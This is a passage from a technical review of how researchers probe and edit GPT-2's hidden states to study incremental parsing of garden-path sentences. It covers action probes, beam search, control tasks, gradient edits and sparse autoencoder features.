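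A probe scores single actions, and the most probable next action can be the start of a bad parse. Eisape and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which keeps several partial parses with weights. Partial parses are hard to compare halfway between two words, because one may have needed three actions and another only one. Their search, which they adapted from a method for generative parsers, compares them only when all have brought in the next word. For each word, it works like this:

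1. GPT-2 reads the words so far, which gives the hidden states.
2. For each partial parse in the beam, a smaller search finds the 10 most probable series of legal actions that end in GEN.
3. The weight of each extended parse is its old weight times the probabilities of the new actions.
4. From the resulting pool of up to 100 parses, the search keeps the 10 with the highest weights.

At the last word, the series end with complete trees instead of GEN.

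Suppose GPT-2 has just read "party" in "When the band left the party", and the beam holds one partial parse, with weight 1 and the stack [ROOT, left, the, party]. With invented probabilities from the MLP probe, the best extensions could be these:

| Actions up to the next word | Weight | Stack when the next word arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEFT-ARC, RIGHT-ARC, GEN | 0.95 × 0.58 × 0.95 = 0.52 | [ROOT, left] |
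| LEFT-ARC, GEN | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | [ROOT, left, party] |
| GEN | 0.04 | [ROOT, left, the, party] |
| LEFT-ARC, LEFT-ARC, GEN | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.02 | [ROOT, party] |

In the top row, "party" is the object of "left". In the next row, it can still become a subject. A beam of width 10 keeps all four parses, while a beam of width 1 would keep only the object parse.

When "went" arrives, the probe can use a LEFT-ARC to make "party" the subject of "went" in the parse with weight 0.38. If that action has a probability of 0.90, the parse's weight falls to 0.34 and its stack becomes [ROOT, left, went]. The object parse already has the same stack, with a weight of 0.52. The MLP probe's inputs are now the same for both parses, so every later action multiplies both weights by the same number. The object parse therefore stays ahead, although it leaves "went" without a subject.

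This holds whatever the numbers are. "Went" affects the comparison between these two parses only through the probability of attaching "party" to it, which can't be more than 1. The disambiguating word can therefore lower the weight of the correct parse relative to this rival, but never raise it. The correct parse can outrank this rival only if the probe already gave it enough weight before "went".

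Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, call the underlying problem label bias. It affects parsers that predict structure from given words and can't use later words to rescore past decisions. A generative parser avoids it by also multiplying each parse's weight by the probability of the new word given that parse. "Went" is very improbable after a finished object, so the object parse would lose most of its weight. Eisape and colleagues omit this factor because their probe works on a sentence that already exists. Zhou and colleagues also omit it, but their parser, built on the bidirectional model RoBERTa, rescores the whole tree after every word.

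The beam's weights are thus a poor indicator of which reading GPT-2 favors after "went", at least with the MLP and geometric probes. Even if a model strongly favored the subject reading, the search would still rank the object parse first.

### Better predictions, worse parses

Eisape and colleagues compared the probes on the Penn Treebank test set using two measures. Action perplexity measures how well a probe predicts the next correct action given the correct earlier actions. It is the exponential of the average surprisal in nats, so a probe that gives every correct action a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and one that guesses evenly among three actions has a perplexity of 3. Unlabeled attachment score is the share of words that get the right head when the beam search builds the whole parse.

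The no-stack probe had the best perplexity, but the MLP probe parsed more accurately than both the no-stack and geometric probes. Eisape and colleagues expected it to outperform the geometric probe because it assumes less about how the states encode syntax. They reason that a language model as good as GPT-2 is probably a capable incremental parser, so the probe that parses best is likely to match the model's own parsing most closely. They therefore suggest that such models may parse using a stack, though not necessarily using distances.

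The comparison may not support that conclusion, because the two measures differ in more than their scale. The perplexity test always uses the correct action history, while in the parsing test each probe continues from its own earlier actions, including any mistakes. The no-stack probe bases every prediction on its whole action history, so one wrong action gives it a kind of input it was never trained on. The MLP probe uses only the top two words on the stack, regardless of how they got there. It may parse better simply because its errors spread less.

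An ordinary parsing program keeps the stack; the MLP probe doesn't find it in GPT-2. The program picks the two words at the top and passes their hidden states to the probe. Those states only need to indicate how two given words are likely to connect, so the same probe could work on a model that kept no record of which words were still waiting for a head. The result does show that a stack is a useful way to query GPT-2's states.

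Reading a stack directly out of the model's current state would be better evidence that the model has one. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) did something like this with transformers trained only on strings of brackets. Linear probes predicted the stack depth (the number of brackets of a given type still open) from the hidden state at each position. The paper does not claim that the models use this information.

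*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested that on a one-layer transformer. The strings contained up to eight types of bracket, each balanced separately, and the model had to predict which brackets could come next. Singh took the main direction in the weights of a depth probe and removed it from the model's final states. The share of strings on which every prediction was correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

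This is evidence that the model uses depth, but only at the last step. Singh changed the states just before the output layer and didn't rerun the transformer, and the output layer needs information about whether any bracket is open in order to allow a closing one. Depth also holds much less information than a parser's stack. For these languages, a counter for each bracket type is enough, whereas a parser must track which words are waiting and in what order.

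### Verb transitivity and mismatched endings

Parsing accuracy on newspaper text is weak evidence of how the probes handle garden paths, so Eisape and colleagues also tested them on ambiguous openings. They took the NP/Z sentences from Futrell and colleagues and added several kinds of ending. For the band sentence, one ending fits the subject reading ("went on"), one fits the object reading, one fits both ("that was raging"), and one, a period straight after "party", fits neither.

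In one test, they changed the verb. "Even though the band left the party" is ambiguous, while "Even though the band performed the party" should favour the subject reading, because "performed" is unlikely to take "the party" as its object. They measured GPT-2's surprisal over the whole ending, including the final period.

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the result. The caption of the chart implies that a positive difference means higher surprisal after "performed". The text defines the difference the other way round and reports that the subject-reading ending is more surprising after a transitive verb. The text is right here: in both GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL, "went on" has a higher surprisal after "left the party" than after "performed the party". This also matches the effect of transitivity that Futrell and colleagues found in large LSTMs. (Another sentence in the paper has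 transitive verbs favouring the subject reading, which is the same slip again.)

The MLP probe's output changed along with the model's. The probe gave more weight to the subject reading after an intransitive verb, so the arc from the verb to the noun, which makes "party" an object, got less probability after "performed" than after "left". The noun phrase is the same in both sentences, and a relative clause is about as likely to follow it in either, so the usual ambiguity of GEN is less of a concern here than in a single sentence.

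Eisape and colleagues were surprised that the verb made no difference to the surprisal of endings that fit the object reading. If the model moves weight from one reading to the other, both kinds of ending should change. But because surprisal is logarithmic, the two changes can differ in size. Suppose the subject reading has a weight of 0.20 after "performed" and 0.05 after "left". Its endings are then 1.39 nats more surprising after "left". The object reading goes from 0.80 to 0.95, which makes its endings only 0.17 nats less surprising, and researchers could easily miss a change that small. On this account, GPT-2 would still give the object reading more weight after "performed", even though that reading hardly makes sense.

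The probe and the model could also agree simply because both learned about the same verbs from text. The hidden state of "performed" almost certainly identifies the word, and the treebank contains plenty of evidence about which verbs take objects. A probe could learn those facts in training and apply them to the band sentence even if GPT-2 had computed no parse of it.

In the other test, Eisape and colleagues gave each probe a complete parse and measured the parse's negative log-likelihood with two endings, one that matched the parse and one that belonged to the opposite reading. All three probes assigned the parse a lower likelihood with the mismatched ending, and the difference was largest for the MLP probe.

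The probes respond to the words after the ambiguity, but the test holds the parse fixed and changes the ending, so some of the penalty could come from the parse of the ending itself. For example, when the object reading ends with "we stayed", its parse makes "stayed" the head of "we". The same actions applied to "went on" make "on" the head of "went", and a probe can score that low without using any information about whether the band left the party. A stricter test would keep "went on" and compare the two parses of the same sentence, but label bias would distort the MLP probe's scores in that comparison.

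### Has the probe learned to parse by itself?

The worry about verbs is one case of a general objection to probes. Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the words, so a powerful enough classifier with enough training data could learn almost any task from them. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same type of probe on a control task with random answers, which it can learn only by memorising. In the control task for finding heads, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

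They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. The bilinear probe in the table scores pairs of words with a single matrix, and each MLP has hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Probe | Correct heads (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

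The MLPs found more of the correct heads than the bilinear probe did, but they learned the random rules about as well as the real syntax, so the extra accuracy may come from the MLPs' capacity. Narrower layers and stronger penalties on large weights improved selectivity, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary.

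Eisape and colleagues' MLP probe is the kind that should cause concern. It has three layers, each at least 768 units wide, with dropout between them, and it was trained on the same treebank. They acknowledge this type of confound but report no control task. The probe's lead over the geometric probe is hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-2 may encode syntax in a way that no linear map can capture, or the larger probe may just have learned more from the treebank.

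Even a good selectivity score wouldn't be conclusive. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity by giving each word the same answer every time. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorize each word's answer. This matters for garden paths, where the right action for the same words depends on the context.

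*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. It dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the correct labels given the hidden states. A probe that is accurate only because of its large capacity scores badly on this measure, so no separate control task is needed to detect it. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives control tasks as the baseline for probes.

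Selectivity also depends on how the control is set up. Singh reports selectivities of 48.8 to 85.8 percentage points for probes of bracket depth, but the control probe was trained on scrambled labels and tested on the true ones. It would have done badly however much it had memorised, so those figures mostly show that the real probe beats chance, even though they are far higher than any in the table.

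One could also test the probe on sentences without the words it might have memorised. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention earlier findings that syntactic probes can fail on Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but use invented words. If an action probe still separated the two readings when the verb was absent from the probe's training data, memorisation of particular verbs couldn't explain the result.

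The strongest reply to the objection is an experiment in which Eisape and colleagues changed GPT-2's hidden states to make a probe's output match a chosen reading. If the probe had merely learned to parse the treebank, there would be no obvious reason for this change to shift GPT-2's own predictions towards that reading. Only changes made using the MLP probe produced the expected shifts.

### Does the probe assume the wrong mechanism?

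In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) object that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the language model is unlikely to encode. GPT-2 learned from raw text with no stacks or arcs marked, and arc-standard is one of several parsing systems that would produce the same trees.

A probe can read information out of a model without working the way the model does. If the states of "left" and "party" contain information about how the two words are likely to connect, an arc-standard probe can use it even if GPT-2 has nothing resembling a stack. Such a probe can therefore support the claim that GPT-2's states carry information about partial parses, but not the stronger claim that GPT-2's parsing is stack-based, because the stack may exist only in the probe.

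Hanna and Mueller themselves used the MLP probe in this more modest way. They trained it on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and applied it to the verb and the final noun of openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", without the parser around it. At every layer except the last, where the probe worked badly, it favoured the object arc for NP/Z openings and GEN for NP/S openings. (They call the object arc LEFT-ARC. By Eisape and colleagues' definitions it is RIGHT-ARC, since the verb is below the noun on the stack.)

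Hanna and Mueller also tested the probe on openings that should allow only one reading. It generally gave the right action a higher probability, but it did poorly on NP/Z openings whose verb takes no object, such as "After the politician arrived the bill". In most cases it still gave both actions some probability. They concluded that the probe was somewhat less sensitive than the model's own predictions to which readings are possible.

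The probability left on an object arc after "arrived" is an error, but the probability left on GEN after "rejected the bill" may not be. Although "the bill" has to be an object there, GEN can still be correct because a relative clause may follow. Hanna and Mueller take GEN to mean that there is no relation between the words, which makes the probe look less accurate on "rejected" than it may be.

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether the probe relied on the same features as the model. They had already identified the sparse features, or small interpretable components of the hidden states, that most affected whether Pythia predicted a continuation of one reading or the other. They then looked for the features that most affected the probe's choice between the object arc and GEN. In layers 3 and 4, which contain recognisably syntactic features, the probe's top features included 35 to 45% of those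 that most affected the model's predictions, compared with almost none expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the probe reads something relevant to the model. But the overlap was highest, at 60 to 80%, among the initial word vectors, before the model had combined any words. Much of what the probe and the model share is therefore information about individual words, as one would expect if knowledge of particular verbs explains part of the probe's success.

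### Probing without causal tests, and the missing larger models

Few studies of syntax in language models intervene to test whether the model uses the structure in question. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers that appeared up to July 2025, and found that only 19% intervened on the model. The other 81% used purely observational methods, which include studies of model behaviour as well as probing.

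Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues suspect that a preference for publishing positive results contributed to this. They also point out that probes succeed about equally often on all kinds of syntax, while the models' behaviour is clearly better on some kinds than on others. This suggests that a successful probe is not a reliable sign of knowledge that the model uses. Probing has become less common since 2022, possibly because researchers are more aware of its limits. The number of studies that probed bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

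Researchers have since probed much larger models, but with different tools. For example, Diego-Simón et al. and Chen and Chin used distance probes, which can't represent an unfinished parse.

The closest recent work on garden paths is Ding's *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026). Ding trained a linear probe to tell whether a noun phrase is an object or a subject, as with "the deer" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The training examples had no comma before the noun phrase. On new examples with a comma there, the probe was still 96 to 99% accurate in all seven models tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A linear probe that works despite a change in punctuation is less likely than a wide MLP to have memorised its training examples. But this probe only classifies one noun phrase, and it doesn't show which other words still need a head.

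As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a stack or action probe for a natural-language model larger than GPT-2-XL. Hanna and Mueller's version used a model about half the size of the smallest GPT-2. It is therefore unknown whether an MLP action probe would still parse better than a no-stack probe in a model with tens of billions of parameters.

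## Editing hidden states toward a chosen parse

Training an action probe changes the probe's weights while the language model's hidden states stay fixed. In a gradient edit, researchers instead fix the weights of both the probe and the language model, then change the hidden states until the probe outputs a parse they have chosen. If the model's predictions depend on the information the probe uses, those predictions should change to suit the new parse. Eisape and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with NP/Z openings such as "Even though the band left the party".

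### One edit, step by step

1. GPT-2 processes the opening up to a certain layer, which gives a hidden state for each word.
2. The researchers choose a parse state. After "party", the actions continue with RIGHT-ARC for the object reading and with GEN for the subject reading.
3. The probe assigns a probability to that parse state. The gradient of this probability shows how fast it would rise if each number in the hidden states increased slightly.
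4. The researchers add a small multiple of the gradient to the states, recompute the gradient, and repeat.
5. GPT-2's remaining layers continue from the edited states, and the researchers compare the surprisal of each ending with its surprisal without the edit.

Each update in step 4 has the form

$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon \, \nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

where *a* is the chosen parse state and ε is a small step size.

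Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the state of "party" consists of just two numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1.4. A very simple probe chooses between GEN and RIGHT-ARC, with

$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma(2h_1 - h_2)$$

At the start this is σ(−1) = 0.27, so the probe favours the object reading. The gradient is P(1 − P) × (2, −1), or about (0.39, −0.20). With ε = 0.5, the first step adds half of that to the state, and two more steps are enough to reverse the probe's preference:

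| Steps taken | State of "party" | P(GEN) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.20, 1.40) | 0.27 |
| 1 | (0.40, 1.30) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0.63, 1.18) | 0.52 |
| 3 | (0.88, 1.06) | 0.67 |

The probe's output was bound to change because the procedure is designed to change it. The effect on the next-word prediction depends on how GPT-2's later layers use the state. Suppose they lower the surprisal of "went" by 1 nat for each unit of *h*<sub>1</sub>. The edit raised *h*<sub>1</sub> by 0.68, so "went" becomes 0.68 nats less surprising and about twice as probable. If instead the later layers respond only to *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>2</sub>, which is 3.0 both before and after the edit, the prediction stays the same even though the probe's parse changes.

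A real edit in the smallest GPT-2 changes 768 numbers per word, and the gradient of a nonlinear probe changes direction from step to step. The parse state also includes earlier actions that both readings share, such as attaching "the" to "band", and an edit toward either reading can strengthen those too. Comparing the two edits with each other is therefore more informative than comparing one of them with no edit.

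### From whole sentences in BERT to unfinished ones in GPT-2

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, introduced the method with BERT, which fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. They used 60 NP/Z sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb such as "immediately" in the blank makes "the vet" the subject of "ran", while "she" makes "the vet" the object of "scratched". They edited BERT's states toward the complete tree for one reading or the other, using structural probes for distance and depth, as well as distance probes with two or three layers. An optimiser adjusted the states until the probe's error had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row.

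Edits through the three-layer distance probe had the intended effect. Edits toward the subject reading made adverbs significantly more probable than edits toward the object reading did at layers 5 to 19, and more probable than no edit did at layers 4 to 13. The results were similar for 243 sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the choice between "was" and "were" depends on whether the woman saw both of them or only the boy. Edits through the depth probe produced no consistent change, although that probe also predicted words' depth in the parse tree well.

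The procedure resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. Tucker and colleagues point out that an attack aims for a wrong answer, whereas both of their target parses are valid for the sentence. This removes one reason to distrust the result, but editing toward a valid parse can still create a hidden state that no sentence would produce.

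In these sentences, BERT's input already includes "ran", and the edit changes the state of "ran" along with the others. Eisape and colleagues instead edited toward an incomplete structure before any of the ending was in the input. In their target for the subject reading, "party" has no head yet, which a distance probe can't express. Nothing in the input indicates that a verb is coming, so their edit tests whether a partial parse guides the model's predictions, while the BERT edit tests how the model fills a gap in an otherwise complete sentence.

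The edit also has fewer ways to take effect in GPT-2. It can change the prediction made at "party", and it can affect later words that attend to the edited states. An edit at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2 leaves ten more layers in which later words can do so. An edit after the last layer could affect only the prediction of the next word, because no later word attends to the state of "party" after that point.

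### Redundant copies and dropout

Tucker and colleagues also edited a version of BERT trained to answer questions. One test sentence was "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by the question "Who had the telescope?" The trees that the probe read from the edited states had the intended structure, but the model's answers did not reliably match that structure. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use the syntax that the probe detects, but admitted that the experiment couldn't prove it.

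Tucker, Eisape and colleagues offered another explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). Suppose a hidden state contains two identical copies of the parse. The probe may learn to read only the second copy, while the model's later layers use only the first. An edit made using the probe then changes only the second copy, so the prediction does not change.

To look for duplicated information in BERT's hidden states, they split each state into halves and estimated how much information each half carried about the depth of words in the tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats, but the whole state carried only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the whole would have carried about 4.8 nats, so much of the information must be in both halves.

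To fix this, they applied dropout to the probe's input. During training, dropout hides a random selection of the numbers in the hidden state, with a new selection for each batch. Because either copy of the information may be hidden, the probe learns to use both. Its gradient then spreads over both copies, so an edit also changes the one the model uses.

With a dropout rate of 0.4, edits moved the answers of a question-answering BERT in the expected direction. Without dropout, the depth probe's effects on this model were noisy and the distance probe's were small. In the version of BERT that fills in blanks, the depth probe now worked too. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting trees, so better parsing doesn't explain the improvement. Undertrained probes may also explain part of the original null result, since Tucker and colleagues found that the distance probe had a smaller effect after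 30 rounds of training than after 100.

Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another answered "yes" to every ambiguous test item, and no edit changed the probabilities by more than 1%, even with dropout rates up to 0.9. A single failed edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use syntactic structure, because the probe may have missed the information the model uses. Failures across many dropout rates are better evidence that these two models did not use it, at least on those items.

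For GPT-2, Eisape and colleagues trained two versions of their probes. The version for measuring parsing and predicting behaviour had no dropout on the hidden states, while the version for editing had a dropout rate of 0.4, which they found improved the edits. The parsing scores therefore come from probes with different weights from those used for editing. Dropout spreads the probe's gradient over everything associated with a parse, so an edit is less likely to miss what the model uses but more likely to change other things too.

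### What happened to GPT-2's predictions

Eisape and colleagues edited toward both readings at every layer of GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL, then measured the surprisal of four kinds of ending. The table shows their expectations and the results for edits through the MLP probe, which reads the states of the top two words on the stack:

| Ending | Example after "the party" | Expected change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
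| Zero-complement (subject reading) | "went on" | more likely after an edit toward the subject reading | as expected |
| Object | "we stayed" | more likely after an edit toward the object reading | as expected |
| Both | "that was raging" | more likely after either edit | hard to interpret |
| Neither | a period | no change | hard to interpret |

The effects on the first two kinds of ending were significant at several layers of both models. The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where editing toward the subject reading made endings like "went on" more probable.

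The paper describes this rise as about eightfold, or "3 nats", but 3 nats is a factor of about 20. An eightfold rise is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats, so "nats" may be a mistake for "bits". If 3 nats is correct, the rise is about twentyfold.

Even the smaller figure is a large relative increase, but it can be consistent with the paper's description of its effects as "small in absolute terms". An ending with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is still improbable at 8 or 20 in 10,000, and the figure describes only the best layer of one model. The edit raises the probability that GPT-2 assigns to a main verb, but the model still does not behave as if it had adopted the subject reading.

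The unclear result for "that was raging" may be partly due to a mistaken expectation. In arc-standard, a relative clause requires GEN straight after "party" on either reading. An edit toward the subject reading favours GEN and should make the clause more likely, but an edit toward the object reading favours an immediate RIGHT-ARC and should make it less likely. A model that followed the probe's parser exactly would therefore not raise the probability of this ending after both edits.

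The period is a more serious problem. It is ungrammatical on both readings, so shifting the balance between them should not change its probability. It is also the experiment's closest thing to an unrelated prediction. If the edits change its probability, they are affecting something besides the choice between the readings.

Eisape and colleagues found no usable layer-by-layer pattern in which edits through the geometric probe or the no-stack probe had the expected effects. They take the MLP probe's success as some evidence for a stack-based account. The failures are hard to interpret, though, for the same reason that Tucker's were. The no-stack probe also reads the history of parser actions, which an edit to GPT-2's states does not change, and it may depend too heavily on that history to give a useful gradient. The geometric probe can favour GEN only by pushing the projected states of "left"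 and "party" apart, but GPT-2 could represent the two readings without using that distance.

### How an edit could succeed without changing a parse

Edits through the MLP probe toward either parse made the matching ending more likely. General damage to GPT-2 should make most sensible endings less likely, so the edits did more than disturb the model. Unlike some other methods, this one computes the gradient without using GPT-2's next-word predictions, so it can't select a change just because it produces "went".

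*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of finding a single direction in the hidden states that controls a grammatical choice, using 29 tasks and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. One method, distributed alignment search, optimises the direction for its effect on the model's output. In the largest model its average effect, measured as a change in log odds, was 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a direction taken from a linear probe. But the method could also make the model produce arbitrary pairings, such as "dog" where "he" belonged and "give" where "she" belonged. After Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on such pairings, the probe had the larger effect, 3.79 to 2.48. Their probes were linear, so this only indirectly supports a three-layer MLP.

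The edits therefore support the claim that the MLP probe reads information connected to GPT-2's predictions. That information could be an arc between "left" and "party", but it could also be, for example, a fact about the verb. An edit toward the subject reading might make the state of "left" more like the state of "performed", which rarely takes an object like "the party". "Went on" would then become more likely even if GPT-2 never computed a parse. The strong effect at layer 2 fits this explanation because early states are still close to the word vectors, but it also fits the parse explanation because an early edit leaves more layers to act on it. Editing only the state of "party" would help to distinguish the two explanations.

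The state of "party" raises a different problem, because GPT-2 predicts the next word from it. A probe could learn to choose an action from that prediction, since a likely "that" calls for GEN and a likely comma usually means that the noun phrase is over. An edit would then change the prediction directly. The probe is more likely to rely on the prediction in late layers than at layer 2. Such an edit would mainly affect the first word of the ending, so surprisal for each word would be more informative than the total.

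An edit can also produce the right output through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with a tiny network that has three hidden units and answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the A and B inputs to each of the two B inputs. Both answers changed to "A", one because the first unit became active, as it does for a natural A input, and the other because the third unit became active, which no natural input causes. The two interventions look equally successful if only the outputs are checked.

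Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention push hidden states away from their natural distribution, but they stress that whether this does harm depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. The three did not include probe-based gradient edits, but nothing in the update formula for those edits keeps a state close to natural ones. Tucker and colleagues may have encountered this problem in 2022, when they edited a question-answering model's states toward the correct parse. The edits improved the model's scores, but with the highest dropout rates the benefit shrank when they pushed the probe's error very low. They suspected that the states had become unlike any the model normally produces.

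How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, including the smallest GPT-2. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so any intervention that relied on them succeeded by the wrong route. On a task with "he" and "she", distributed alignment search found the easily detectable kinds of pathway and used them for 81 to 100% of its successes. Measuring how far an edited state was from the nearest natural one did not reveal these cases, and on that task did worse than guessing.

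In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This check can miss unnatural combinations of units that are each within their normal range, and Liu and Chen did not try edits along a probe's gradient. Still, a hidden route now seems less likely in GPT-2 than the simpler explanation that the edit changes information about the verb.

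### Controls that would separate the explanations

Eisape and colleagues report no random edits of equal size. Adding a random vector of the same length as the real edit to the same words at the same layer would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the endings. In the *CausalGym* tests, random directions had almost no effect, with averages between 0.01 and 0.05. But those interventions only exchanged the small component that two sentences had along the random direction, so a full-length random edit could have a larger effect.

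Such a baseline can change the conclusion. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four attention heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In openings like "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend to "bed". On a scale from 0 (GPT-2 treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. But when they did the same to four random heads, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of simulations, too often to call the syntax heads special. On a second measure, based on the whole next-word distribution, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, which is evidence that the syntax heads are special.

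In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edit changes only what it should, which a comparison with a random edit can't show. They changed whether BERT represented a subject as singular or plural, then used additional probes, trained on separate data, to check whether that change had worked and whether the grammatical number of another nearby noun had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, gradient edits through MLP probes in the last layer scored 0.73 to 0.89 for making the intended change, but 0.37 to 0.40 for leaving the other noun's number unchanged. A linear method scored 1.00 and 0.72, respectively.

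In layers 1 to 9, gradient edits balanced the two scores better than any other method Canby and colleagues tried. This is mildly encouraging for an effect at layer 2 of GPT-2, although they tested a different model and property. The same check would be easy to adapt to the band sentence. If a separately trained probe doesn't also detect the subject reading after an edit, the edit may have exploited a quirk of the first probe.

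A similar test checks whether an edit changes unrelated predictions in the model's output. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) use three controls in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. An intervention on subject-verb agreement should not affect the choice between irrelevant words like "dog" and "run", or a different construction, such as the gender of a pronoun. But it should carry over to grammatical words that the intervention was not trained on.

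For the band sentence, an edit toward the subject reading should make many main verbs more likely after "the party", including "was", "ended" and "continued". It should leave the ratio of "was" to "were" roughly unchanged, because "party" is still singular. It should also have little effect in "The band left the party", where there is no earlier "even though" to allow another main clause. If the probability of "went" rose as much there as in the original sentence, the edit would probably be raising the probability of verbs in general.

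States from real sentences give a more natural comparison. Researchers can take the states of "the party" from the version with a comma after "left" and put them into the version without it. GPT-2 produced these states while reading "the party" as a subject, although they may also carry information about the comma. If the probe's edit has isolated the parse, it should reproduce much of this replacement's effect.

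Ding made both comparisons in newer models, while studying how a garden-path sentence makes object readings more likely in later text. Shifting the noun phrase's states toward the subject reading, along a linear probe's direction, reduced this effect more than shifting them along random directions in only three of seven models. In six of the seven, it reduced the effect less than replacing the whole states with those from the comma version. A probe can therefore classify a noun phrase's role almost perfectly and still capture only part of the information the model uses.

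## Finding and switching the features that favour each reading

A gradient edit can change only what its probe has learned to detect, which researchers must choose in advance. Hanna and Mueller instead measured whether a model's next-word predictions favoured the object reading or the subject reading, then searched for the parts of its internal states that affected those predictions. They asked only afterwards whether those parts had anything to do with syntax.

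### Splitting a hidden state into features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are poor units for such a search, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite a unit in BERT that responds to sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. For a vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

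$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The matrix *W*<sub>e</sub> produces one number for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero to give the features' activations. The matrix *W*<sub>d</sub> combines the active features into an approximation of the original vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b*<sub>e</sub> and *b*<sub>d</sub> to make the approximation accurate while keeping the total activation low, so most features are zero on any given word. The training data contain no grammatical labels.

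Each feature has its own direction *v*<sub>i</sub>, which is a column of *W*<sub>d</sub>. The original vector is therefore a sum:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_d + \epsilon$$

where ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Suppose the state of "bill" is (1.0, 0.8). A "noun" feature has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 0.4, and an "object" feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.0. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives exactly (1.0, 0.8). Turning the object feature off leaves (0.4, 0), which still marks "bill" as a noun but no longer as an object.

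Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained the autoencoders that Hanna and Mueller used for Pythia-70m. Each layer has separate autoencoders for the hidden states, the output of attention and the output of the small network after it. The vectors have 512 numbers, and each autoencoder has 32,768 features. The part that the autoencoders left unexplained, ε, made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Crowdworkers rated the features significantly more interpretable than individual units of the network.

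### The effect of removing one feature

To find the features that matter for a prediction, one needs a number that summarises the prediction. Hanna and Mueller used

$$m = P(\text{object-reading ending}) - P(\text{"was"})$$

where the object-reading ending is a comma or a period, depending on the construction. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in *m* when the feature's activation is set to 0:

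$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

If *m* is 0.15 in the normal run and 0.05 without the feature, the indirect effect is −0.10. Features that support the object reading therefore have negative scores, and those that support the subject reading have positive scores.

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature at every word. A gradient gives an estimate for many features at once:

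$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = -a \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is the slope of *m* multiplied by the change in activation from *a* to 0. (Hanna and Mueller print the formula without the minus sign, but the signs of their reported scores match the definition above.)

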